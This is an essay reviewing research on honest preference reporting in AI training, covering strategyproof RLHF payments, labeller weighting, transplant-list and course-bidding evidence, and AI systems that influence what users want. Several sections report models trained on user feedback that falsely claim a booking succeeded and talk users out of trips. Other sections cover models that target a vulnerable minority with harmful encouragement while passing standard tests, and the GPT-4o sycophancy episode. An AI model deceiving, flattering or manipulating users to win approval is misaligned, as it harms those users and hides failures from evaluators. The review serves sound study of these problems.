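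Calculating what a group owes takes an extra training run for every group, because the provider has to know what the model would have been like without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early, or using versions of the model saved during the main run. Stopping early keeps honesty optimal but can produce negative payments. Using saved versions avoids negative payments but weakens the guarantee that honesty is optimal. For many common training penalties, Sun and colleagues also prove that any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report, so a provider can't avoid these tradeoffs by using a completely different formula.

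This payment works for rules that add up welfare but not for the product rule or MaxMin-RLHF, so an employer who wanted everyone to be equally well off would need another way to keep people honest.

Sun and colleagues tested their payment rule on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. In one test, a group that wanted harmless answers shared a model with a group that wanted funny ones. In the other, one group cared about the quality of summaries and the other about their faithfulness to the original. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how far its preferences differed from the other group's. Without payments, either lie got the group a model it liked better, but with payments, honesty was its best choice in every case. The researchers calculated what each lie would gain, so the tests confirm how the incentives work but don't show how people would behave.

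Strategyproofness also rules out only gains by one person, or one group, acting alone. Suppose two of the five people prefer A by £1 and both claim to prefer it by £10. A beats B by £20 to £3. A would still have won by £10 to £3 if either of them had been absent, so neither has changed the result alone. They therefore pay nothing, and the other three are worse off.

### Giving accurate labellers more weight

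If a developer can later find out which answer was better, it can reward honesty without charging anyone. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask each labeller for the probability that one answer is better than another. The system takes a weighted average of these probabilities and trains the model on it. Once customers have used the model, the system learns which answer they preferred, and updates each labeller's weight:

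new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The step size α determines how much weight a labeller loses for a given error. Suppose a labeller thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer. If they report 70%, their expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If they exaggerate and report 100%, it is 0.30, so they can expect to lose more weight. No other report has a lower expected error than the honest one. As the number of rounds grows, the system's average error also approaches that of the best single labeller, or falls below it.

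Whether a feedback rule rewards honesty depends on its exact formula. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for a report within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who thinks the chance is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 from an honest report, but 0.6 from a report of 80% or more. The paper also proves that some popular weighting schemes are not truthful. In one common type, which estimates the right answers from the workers' own reports, workers can gain weight by agreeing with the majority.

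These results assume that people want weight for its own sake, perhaps because the platform pays more to those who have more of it. But as *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, labellers may care about what the final model does. Such a labeller could report honestly for months to build up weight, then use it to push the model towards their view on a question they care about.

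What labellers want also determines whether the median encourages honesty. In the 2024 paper by Hao and Duan, each labeller wants the system to select their own report as the median, so they try to guess what the median will be, and they can all end up reporting the same arbitrary number. In the median method for RLHF, labellers want a model they like, so they have no reason to guess the median.

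An even bigger problem for stated satisfaction is that somebody has to know the right answer. The 2026 paper is mainly about questions such as whether a certain road is congested. In California, a navigation company can check this afterwards against data from nearly 40,000 sensors in the road surface. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check, and no sensor can measure how much Ben enjoyed an answer. The 2024 paper uses customers' preferences as the right answer, which means treating labellers' tastes as predictions of what customers will like. Labellers who honestly report unusual tastes will then make bad predictions and lose influence.

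In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, a framework meant to encourage both effort and honesty. They say they hope to prove its guarantees. *Users as Annotators* observes that most work on incentives for annotators assumes they are contracted professionals. Even a complete proof might therefore not help a company that learns from anonymous users.

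### What counts as a true preference

All these proofs assume that a person has a fixed true preference and compare their report with it. Sometimes that preference may not exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that annotators' answers often don't express any real preference, especially on complex questions about values. If an annotator has no settled view about which of two answers is more harmful, a rule that rewards honesty can't reveal one.

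People can also change their preferences. Suppose Ben doesn't lie but trains himself to prefer style A by £4.60. The payment scheme will give him style A and charge him £4, just as if he had always felt that way. Under the median method, his new taste will have no effect while he is alone in it, but if two of his colleagues acquire it too, the median will move to their side. If the assistant learns from his work, the work will now reflect his new taste, and he loses nothing by showing it.

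Ben may still decide the taste is not worth acquiring, for instance because he would have to pay for it. But a proof that honesty is his best policy doesn't settle this, because it compares the reports a person with given tastes could make, not the tastes a person could have. Dworkin's Louis reports his love of plovers' eggs truthfully, so a strategyproof rule gives him no reason to act differently.

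## Whether people exaggerate when their reports decide what they get

People who could gain by lying may still tell the truth, either because they don't know how the rule works or because they dislike lying. The evidence closest to AI training comes from experiments where people know an algorithm is learning from them, but few of these experiments make them compete for anything. The best evidence on competition comes from hospitals and a business school that shared out scarce places according to what people reported.

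### People who know that an algorithm is learning

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and studied how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. They told half of these people to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest only that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so any differences came from what people believed about the algorithm.

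People told that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time mattered. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped more songs in the first five seconds. They also made more use of controls the instructions never mentioned, such as the pause button, so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers.

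This shows that people changed their behaviour, but not necessarily that they made false claims. Someone who presses "like" because the algorithm will notice may well like the song. People exaggerating through listening time would have spent longer on their favourites and less time on other songs. There was some sign of this, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes.

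Participants described clearer misreports in the survey afterwards. Nearly half said they adapt their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignore things they like to avoid seeing too much of the same. This understates a taste rather than inflating it, and it harms nobody else because the recommendations are personal. It still matters to a developer who counts likes. In this experiment, a sentence about the algorithm greatly changed how many likes and dislikes people gave, although their taste in music presumably stayed the same.

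In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. All 213 people in the first experiment played as the second player. About half knew that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and this group rejected more offers of $3 or less. They received a bonus of 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round out of 24, so turning down $3 cost them less than a cent on average.

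Someone who would normally accept $3, but rejects it to influence what the AI learns, misrepresents what they are willing to accept. In that experiment, they could also expect to gain from doing so later. But in a second experiment, people did the same when only others would face the AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the incentive in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having people train an AI that would respond to offers in a later session. People still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept unfair offers from them later.

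People in these experiments seem to have been teaching the AI how to treat everyone, not mainly trying to get more for themselves. Their aim resembles the preferences about other people's shares that Dworkin wanted to leave out.

### Votes on chatbots

Some websites rank AI models by showing visitors two answers and asking which is better. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) calculates how far strategic votes could move a model. Extra votes equal to about 10% of the total raised some models by as many as 20 places. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more comparisons. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes earlier research in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of one ranking. It finds that rankings of models for tasks such as web design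 and search are also fragile.

These results show what a group of voters could do, not how often anyone does it. A company that wants its model to look good has an obvious motive to cast false votes, but an ordinary visitor gains almost nothing from doing so.

Honest votes can also change a model that people use every day. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people. Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that its changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. Nothing suggests that users were voting strategically. *PRISM-X* (2026) likewise finds that fine-tuning on people's ratings amplifies the traits that raters reward, including sycophancy. So if a model drifts after a developer adds user feedback, the drift doesn't show that anyone was gaming the feedback.

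Evidence on whether paid labellers lie to steer a model is hard to find. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that earlier research on training with conflicting preferences assumed labellers were truthful. The evidence that labels change for other reasons is better. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), three groups of 46 people compared driving videos to improve a self-driving car. Changing what people believed about the car's abilities changed which videos they preferred. They need not have been lying, since it is reasonable to want a less capable driver to take fewer risks.

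*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. This suggests that most of them were not trying to push the model in a particular direction, since someone who was would probably notice that their choice had been reversed. The finding also means that a strategic labeller would be harder to catch, because a few false labels would look much like other annotators' mistakes.

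### Doctors and the liver waiting list

*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) studies how US hospitals allocated livers at a time when more than 2,000 people a year died waiting for one. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care had priority over everyone else in their area. Transplant centres decided whom to admit to intensive care, so they could move a patient up the list by admitting them. According to press reports, some patients listed as being in intensive care at one Chicago hospital spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when a suitable liver became available. The hospital eventually paid a $2 million fine.

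Since March 2002, priority has no longer depended on whether a patient is in intensive care. The reform replaced the old criteria with a score based on three blood measurements, which are much harder to manipulate. In the following year, the share of transplant patients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average patient was slightly sicker.

Snyder compared areas with one transplant centre to areas where several centres competed for the same livers. A higher score means a sicker patient.

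| | Transplant patients from intensive care, before | After | Average score of those patients, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One centre | 13.8% | 10.4% | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Most livers stayed in the area where they were donated, so a centre with no local rivals had less reason to exaggerate. Before the reform, centres with local rivals used intensive care about twice as much as those without. Sicker patients would not easily explain this, because the patients they put in intensive care were healthier than those elsewhere. The difference also largely disappeared once the incentive was gone.

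Heart transplants show a similar pattern. Snyder cites a 2004 study by Scanlon (not the philosopher) and colleagues, which found that patients in areas with more transplant centres were more likely to be in the top priority category. That link disappeared after a 1999 reform made the category less subjective.

These centres backed false claims about need with real intensive care, which is much more expensive than falsifying a form. Yet Snyder finds no sign that livers went to the wrong patients. Each centre seems to have used intensive care to move its own sickest patients up the waiting list, so the exaggerations roughly cancelled out. The same happens when Ann and Ben both claim c = 3 and end up with 50 units each, except that the hospitals also had to pay for the beds.

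### Course requests at Harvard

Second-year students at Harvard Business School choose ten courses each, and some courses don't have room for everyone who wants them. Each student submits a ranked list, and a computer assigns the courses in rounds. In each round, it gives every student in turn the highest course on their list that still has space. The order of students is random at first and reverses after every round.

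This gives students a reason to lie. Suppose Ben's favourite course never fills up, but his second favourite fills up in the first round. If he ranks them honestly, he will use his first turn on a seat he could have had later and will probably miss the other course. He would do better to rank the popular course first.

In May, the school asked students to name their five favourite courses in a poll that didn't allocate any seats. To check for exaggeration, Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, compared the answers of the 456 students who responded with the lists the same students submitted in July, which did count towards allocation. Demand had changed significantly for about half of the 83 courses. It fell for 26 of the 47 courses that had spare seats in a trial run, and rose for none of them. Of the 12 courses that were at least twice oversubscribed, demand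 rose for seven and fell for none.

To check whether the students had changed their minds after hearing which courses were popular, Budish and Cantillon ran another poll in January, after the school had settled everyone's courses. This time, demand for only 16% of the courses differed significantly from May, and the changes had no systematic connection with popularity. Only 163 students answered, so the poll could have missed some changes. It is still good evidence that most of the students' tastes had stayed the same and that their July lists were misreports.

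About 82% of the students submitted lists consistent with doing the best they could for themselves. An honest list can also pass that test, so the share who lied may be lower.

In simulations with honest lists, 83% of students would have got their favourite course, but only 60% did with the lists they submitted. Budish and Cantillon could show that lying left 45% of students worse off and 5.5% better off. The effect on the rest depended on preferences the researchers couldn't observe.

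Removing the incentive to lie would not have helped. Under a well-known strategyproof rule, the computer would draw students in a random order and give each one all ten courses at once. Only 47% would have got their favourite course, because students drawn early would get even their tenth choice before those drawn late got any course. A school that can't find a better strategyproof rule may be better off tolerating some lying.

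### How much people will give up to stay honest

People are much more honest in the standard laboratory test of lying than the evidence above suggests. In a typical version, someone rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid more for a higher one. Nobody else can tell whether a particular report is false, but researchers know what a large group of honest people would report on average.

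Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If people are paid $1 per point for the die roll they report, those who are honest make $3.50 on average and those who always claim a six make $6. People who lied as much as the average participant in these studies would make about $4.10.

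Larger stakes made little difference, although the most that people could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Repeating the task up to 50 times didn't make people more dishonest either. However, *The truth about lies*, another meta-analysis, of 565 experiments with a wider range of tasks, finds that dishonesty does depend on the size of the reward and that people are more dishonest in the laboratory than in field studies. Neither result is much evidence about how people would behave when they need a liver, which is worth far more than $50.

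Many people also lie a little instead of as much as they can. In the die experiments, they reported a five more often than chance would predict, presumably because a six looks suspicious. If Ben did the same with his satisfaction, he might rate it at 33 when it was 50. In the example where his employer wants equal welfare, this would get him 60 of the 100 units if Ann was honest. Moderate exaggeration can therefore shift a lot of computing time.

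In new experiments with more than 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues tested why people hold back from exaggerating. The best explanations combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. People exaggerated less when the researchers could see the true result, but changing their beliefs about how much others lied had no significant effect on their own reports. This suggests that people won't start lying merely because they think everyone else does. However, one person's lie didn't reduce anyone else's payment in these tests, whereas it would hurt others if they were competing for the same donor livers or places in courses.

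The Harvard students may have been so much more strategic because they didn't think of their lists as statements that could be true or false. Putting a popular course first seems more like making a bid than lying about a die roll. Doctors were also acting for patients who might die, which probably made bending the rules easier to justify.

A satisfaction rating asks people to describe how they feel, but there is no number on a die for them to contradict. Someone can lower their rating from 50 to 40 without feeling that they have lied. The wish to look honest won't restrain them much either, because nobody else can see how satisfied they are. Treiman and colleagues (2023) cite a finding by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal that people cheat more on a coin-tossing task when they report to a machine than when they report to a person. So people might exaggerate to an AI system more than the die experiments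 suggest.

### Whether anyone acquires a taste on purpose

None of these studies shows people acquiring a taste in order to influence what an allocator gives them. The Harvard data come closest to testing for a change of taste, and most of the shift in demand was temporary. But the studies were not designed to detect people like Louis. Cen and colleagues observed people for ten minutes, which is hardly long enough to develop a taste for a different kind of music. Kaplow may well be right that an expensive taste is seldom worth acquiring, but this evidence neither confirms nor refutes his argument.

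*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants returned to play the ultimatum game knowing that their choices would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI before continued to behave as they had during the training, a habit that is the nearest thing here to an acquired taste.

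The people who rejected low offers hadn't set out to become harder to please, and their habit may not reflect any change in what they want. But a false claim might gradually become true. If Ben spends a year acting as though only elaborate answers satisfy him, he may find that he no longer enjoys simple ones. A developer who then checked Ben's ratings against Ben's real tastes would find that they matched.

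### When exaggeration is more likely

Knowing the rule helps people exploit it. Harvard told its students how oversubscribed each course had been in the trial run, which they needed to know to arrange their lists. The music listeners responded to a single sentence about the algorithm, and even without it they seem to have assumed that likes mattered. Most chatbot users know much less about how a company uses their feedback, although they can easily guess that a thumbs-down makes similar responses less likely.

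*Strategic Behavior in Multi-unit Assignment Problems*, an earlier version of Budish and Cantillon's research on the Harvard system, argues that the incentive to exaggerate does not vanish as the number of participants grows. About 900 students took part in that system, but each student's list still directly affected which seats that student got. Similarly, a false claim got Ben 147 units in a group of 100. Group size matters much more when everyone's reports feed into one shared result, such as a chatbot's default tone or a public ranking, because each report has less influence as the group grows.

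Higher stakes probably encourage exaggeration too, especially when they exceed what an experiment can offer. Even among the music listeners, the promise of recommendations led frequent users of music services to rate 4.7 more songs and the others to rate 1.5 more. Requiring people to give something up to make a report should discourage exaggeration, as in the fruit-picking example, but the transplant centres show that people will give up a lot to make a false claim if enough depends on it.

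### When somebody else does the reporting

Transplant centres knew the rules for the liver list, had patients to help and could exaggerate a patient's need without asking the patient to say anything false. An AI agent that reports its user's needs to another system would be in a similar position. It could study the allocation rule and keep sending reports without getting tired. At Harvard, about a third of the course requests that failed the test of self-interest came from students who had misjudged how popular a course would be. An AI agent could probably make fewer of these mistakes.

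Using an agent may also weaken the motives that keep people honest. Suppose Ben tells his agent to get him as much computing time as it can. The agent might report that his satisfaction is 17 when it is really 50. Ben doesn't have to tell the lie himself, and he can blame the agent if someone finds out. Whether the agent would lie depends on its training and his instructions, so a developer could train one to refuse.

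Ben may also be less considerate when he deals with other people's agents. He may well feel worse about taking computing time from Ann than about outbidding her agent for it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports experiments in which people played five economic games, sometimes with an AI making their partner's decisions. In all five, people made choices that led to lower payoffs when they faced an AI than when they faced a human. Nobody in the games had to report a taste, so the results don't show that people would exaggerate more when dealing with an AI.

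## Why an AI rewarded for satisfaction gains from making people easier to please

Louis made himself harder to satisfy, but Cohen remarks that people can get more preference satisfaction by cultivating preferences that are easier to satisfy than their present ones. People do this when they learn to like the town they can afford to live in. An AI system whose score depends on people's satisfaction, and which can influence what they want, could cultivate such preferences in them.

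Suppose Ann and Ben's assistant decides how to use its 100 units of computing time, and training rewards it for making them both as satisfied as possible. As before, welfare is x/c and c starts at 1, so giving each of them 50 units produces a welfare of 50 each. But the assistant could use 20 units to persuade them that a quick answer is as good as a thorough one, which lowers c to 1/2. If it then splits the remaining 80 units equally, each has a welfare of 80. The assistant's score rises by 60%, even though Ann and Ben each get 40 units of work instead of 50.

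The AI could also make only Ben easier to please. If this uses 10 units, equal welfare requires giving Ann 60 of the remaining 90 units and Ben 30, which leaves each with a welfare of 60. Ann now gains from Ben being easier to please, just as she would have lost from his having expensive tastes.

When the score comes from ratings, the assistant can raise it without changing anyone's tastes. If 20 units of flattery lead Ann and Ben to report a satisfaction of 80 when it is really 40, the score is the same as if it were really 80. None of this requires the system to have a plan, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whatever the reason for the high score.

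### People who have learned to expect little

People often lower their expectations without AI's help. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have. The fox never set out to dislike grapes, and it might like them again if someone lowered the branch.

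The economist Amartya Sen discussed a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although Sen saw no reason to think the widows were better off. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described badly malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They seem not to have been angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to expect more. (Dickens's Tiny Tim, who is cheerful despite his disability, raises a similar problem.)

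A developer who relies on ratings can make the same mistake as someone who took the widows' answers at face value. If a user gives low ratings because the assistant handles her language badly, a system that tries to equalise satisfaction will at first devote more effort to her. But if the assistant takes a year to improve, she may by then have stopped asking difficult questions and started giving high ratings when it answers simple ones. If so, the system will move its effort elsewhere.

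A user who has stopped wanting anything better can also lose out under a rule that adds up welfare, because extra effort adds little to her reported satisfaction. Telling her that other users get much better answers would probably lower her ratings, so a system rewarded for those ratings has an incentive not to tell her.

### Whether an easier taste is a real gain

In a thought experiment from 2006, Arneson is married to Sam, has family and friends, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace all these attachments with desires for things like mindless work and television. The new desires would be so easy to satisfy that he would be more satisfied over his lifetime.

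If satisfaction is all that matters, Arneson should take the pill. Rawls objected that views like this treat people as "bare persons", who would give up any loyalty for a life with more satisfaction. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that taking the pill could be worse for Arneson if he would rather keep his attachments, even though he would be glad afterwards that he took it.

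One reply is that people often misjudge what is good for them. A smoker, for example, may give too little weight to how much they will care about their health in twenty years. According to the essay, Arneson's case is different because the smoker will have that later preference anyway, while Arneson will long for television only if he takes the pill. By refusing it, he neglects no preference that he has or will have.

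The essay concludes that we have reason to satisfy people's preferences, but no reason to create preferences just to satisfy them. On this view, Ann and Ben lost out when the assistant lowered their standards, because their welfare, measured by their original standards, fell from 50 to 40.

This seems right about the pill, but it makes adaptive preferences harder to deal with. If only existing preferences count, a programme that teaches people to want more may seem to harm them. One could answer that the women in Andhra Pradesh already wanted their families to be healthy and hadn't known that better water was possible. That will often be true, but then somebody has to decide which of a person's preferences are deeper, and a satisfaction score doesn't contain that information.

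### Models of influence

Most alignment methods assume that preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead studies AI systems whose actions can change what a user wants. In one example, a system can expose a user to conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, influencing him breaks even after two steps and is 800 points ahead after ten.

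Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after moving to the second. If the user would be more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, a system that maximises their satisfaction at each moment will change their preferences, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Making an AI plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. A system trained only to get the next click gains nothing from slowly changing people's tastes, but it may use clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and annoys people later. Chatbot training that scores one answer at a time is closer to this case. The incentive to lower people's standards gradually would be stronger if a developer rewarded a later result, such as whether users come back next month.

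A developer could instead judge everything by the preferences people had at the start. But this would hold a conspiracy theorist to his theories even if he might otherwise have abandoned them. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

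Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of the most cautious allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could come to have. In the conspiracy example, the AI could then only do nothing.

They also point out that the same scores can result from influence that most people would welcome. A child might hate the first piano lesson and love all the later ones. The child's scores would match the conspiracy theorist's, so a system can't tell education from manipulation from the scores alone.

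### A booking assistant that talks people out of booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the failure, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

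The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying about success and instead learned to discourage people from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Because the model couldn't give people what they wanted, it scored better when they wanted it less, which is close to what Cohen's remark suggests.

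In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made only 2% of the users give high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them to do things like use drugs, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing in safety training didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the data.

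The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such strategies without anyone suggesting them. It doesn't show how often this would happen with real people, because language models played all the users and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. Developers who check average behaviour could easily miss a strategy that affects one user in fifty.

### Sycophancy in models that people use

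The best evidence from real products concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them when it shouldn't. Sycophancy wins approval without serving people better, but it doesn't necessarily change what they want.

OpenAI's account of the 2025 GPT-4o update shows how user approval can hide the problem. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers said before the release that its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI released it because the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, quotes a statement that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

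In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy with it or get its comments on their emails. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for a version told to agree with the user. But people found the accurate version less satisfying and less respectful than the others, and their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

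However, the agreeable versions didn't get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. So rewarding a model for such ratings might make an accurate assistant more like the ordinary one, but would give it little incentive to become more agreeable than that.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) finds that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again, but were less willing to repair the conflict. This is some evidence that a model can influence real people's aims while earning their approval, though it doesn't show that they became easier to please.

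### How much of this comes from rewarding approval

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward model makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states something false, and every answer that agrees gets one reward, while every answer that corrects the user gets another. Then

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(s × reward gap)

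Here s measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards, and the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time before training and s is 1. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting, the model will agree 54% of the time after training. If correcting earns one point more, it will agree 14% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap by having public reward models score answers to many questions in which the user had made a mistake. Each question had 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. One remedy is to subtract the gap from the reward for agreeing, which in the example would bring the model back to 30%. But this requires reliably detecting both when the user is wrong and when the answer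 agrees with them.

In the labels themselves, people prefer the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. People often had good reason to prefer agreement, because the user was right.

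For false claims about morals and relationships, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, though the datasets differ in other ways too. If the conjecture is right, users' ratings are a riskier source of rewards than paid annotators' labels.

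Sycophancy has other sources too. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the models' sycophancy came from earlier training on ordinary text and sample answers. These results fit those of Shapira and colleagues, because reward models that favour correction on most questions can reduce sycophancy overall. But Yang and colleagues studied models trained on fixed preference data, so their results don't show what would happen if developers rewarded live users' satisfaction.

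A model can also become more agreeable after training, when it learns about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that developers should stop treating preferences as a fixed target. In their view, people have several layers of preferences, from passing wants to lasting values, and form them partly through interaction with other people and with technology. An AI system will therefore influence what people want even if no one intends it to. Kanwal and Tran propose that the system try to improve people's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them.

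They suggest five constraints:

- The system should not set a person's wants against their deeper commitments.
- The person should endorse the result when they look back on it.
- Their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- The system should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

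The fourth constraint would rule out inventing bad weather in New York. The second would not rule out Arneson's pill, because under it the outcome is judged by the preferences a person has at the end, and by then he is happy with his television. The third would rule out the pill if the limit were strict enough. But a limit on influence doesn't remove the incentive to use all the influence it allows. If Ann and Ben's assistant may lower c only from 1 to 0.9, and uses up 4 units doing so, each of them gets 48 units and a welfare of 53, which is still more than 50.

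The third constraint also needs a baseline for how the person's preferences would have developed otherwise. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. If someone has learned to expect little, limiting change from that baseline would preserve their low expectations. They suggest other baselines for some cases, such as a human tutor in education, but don't settle which to use, how to measure changes in preferences, or how much change to allow. Developers therefore can't yet apply the proposal as a method, though it identifies what they would have to decide and measure.

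### When users and the system push in opposite directions

Under a rule that equalises welfare, users gain by exaggerating their needs, as the transplant centres did for their patients, while the system gains by reducing people's needs. These two incentives may not cancel out. Under a rule that adds up welfare, they may not even be opposed, because Ben gains by claiming that each unit does him a lot of good, and the system's score rises if people really come to feel that way.

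Even when the pressures oppose each other, they tend to affect different people. Exaggeration helps those who understand the rule and are willing to misstate their tastes. Low expectations are more common among people who have had poor service and know of nothing better. The system also can't talk Ben out of a taste he only pretends to have, so it will mainly influence people who report their tastes honestly.

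Suppose Ben's real c is 1 but he claims 1.5, while Ann has become so used to poor answers that her c has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The average is still 1. To equalise reported welfare, the employer gives Ben 75 units and Ann 25. Both then report a welfare of 50, as they did when they were honest, had the same tastes and got 50 units each.

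## Testing people's claims against a standard before they count

When Ann and Ben both report a welfare of 50, their employer can't tell from the numbers that Ben is exaggerating and Ann has stopped expecting anything better. The employer would have to examine the reasons for each report. In a mediated design, this check happens before a report can affect the AI. After a person reports what they want or how satisfied they are, someone else or a program applies a standard that the person does not control, and only the result enters the AI's objective.

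Insurance works in a similar way. A policyholder reports a leak, an assessor compares the damage with the policy, and the insurer pays for whatever the policy covers. The policyholder gains nothing by being more upset about the leak. Capping rewards also limits how much a report can influence them, but a cap restricts all strong claims equally, whereas an assessor is supposed to tell good claims from bad ones.

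Mediated designs differ mainly in what they count as a good claim. Suppose Ben insists that only the longest and most compute-intensive answers satisfy him, while Ann is waiting to use the same computing time. Their ratings imply that c is 3 for Ben and 1 for Ann, so an employer who wanted them equally satisfied would give Ben 75 of the 100 units. Suppose also that Ben is sincere, at least at first.

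### What Ben would want if he knew more

The employer could count only what Ben would want after thinking it over. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* examines Arneson's version of this standard, which counts only calm and fully informed preferences about one's own life. On this view, Arneson describes the good as "an empty basket" that each person fills according to their own considered judgements.

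Ben may want long answers because he thinks they are more reliable. The employer could show him long and short answers and the results of checking them for errors. If he then finds that shorter answers are often good enough, and c falls from 3 to 1.5, equalizing welfare would give him 60 units instead of 75. The standard would also ignore any wish Ben has for Ann to get less than he does, because that is not a preference about his own life.

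But if Ben would still love long answers no matter how much he knew, his claim passes in full and he gets his 75 units. Louis's love of plovers' eggs could pass too, because this standard removes mistakes and an expensive taste need not be a mistake.

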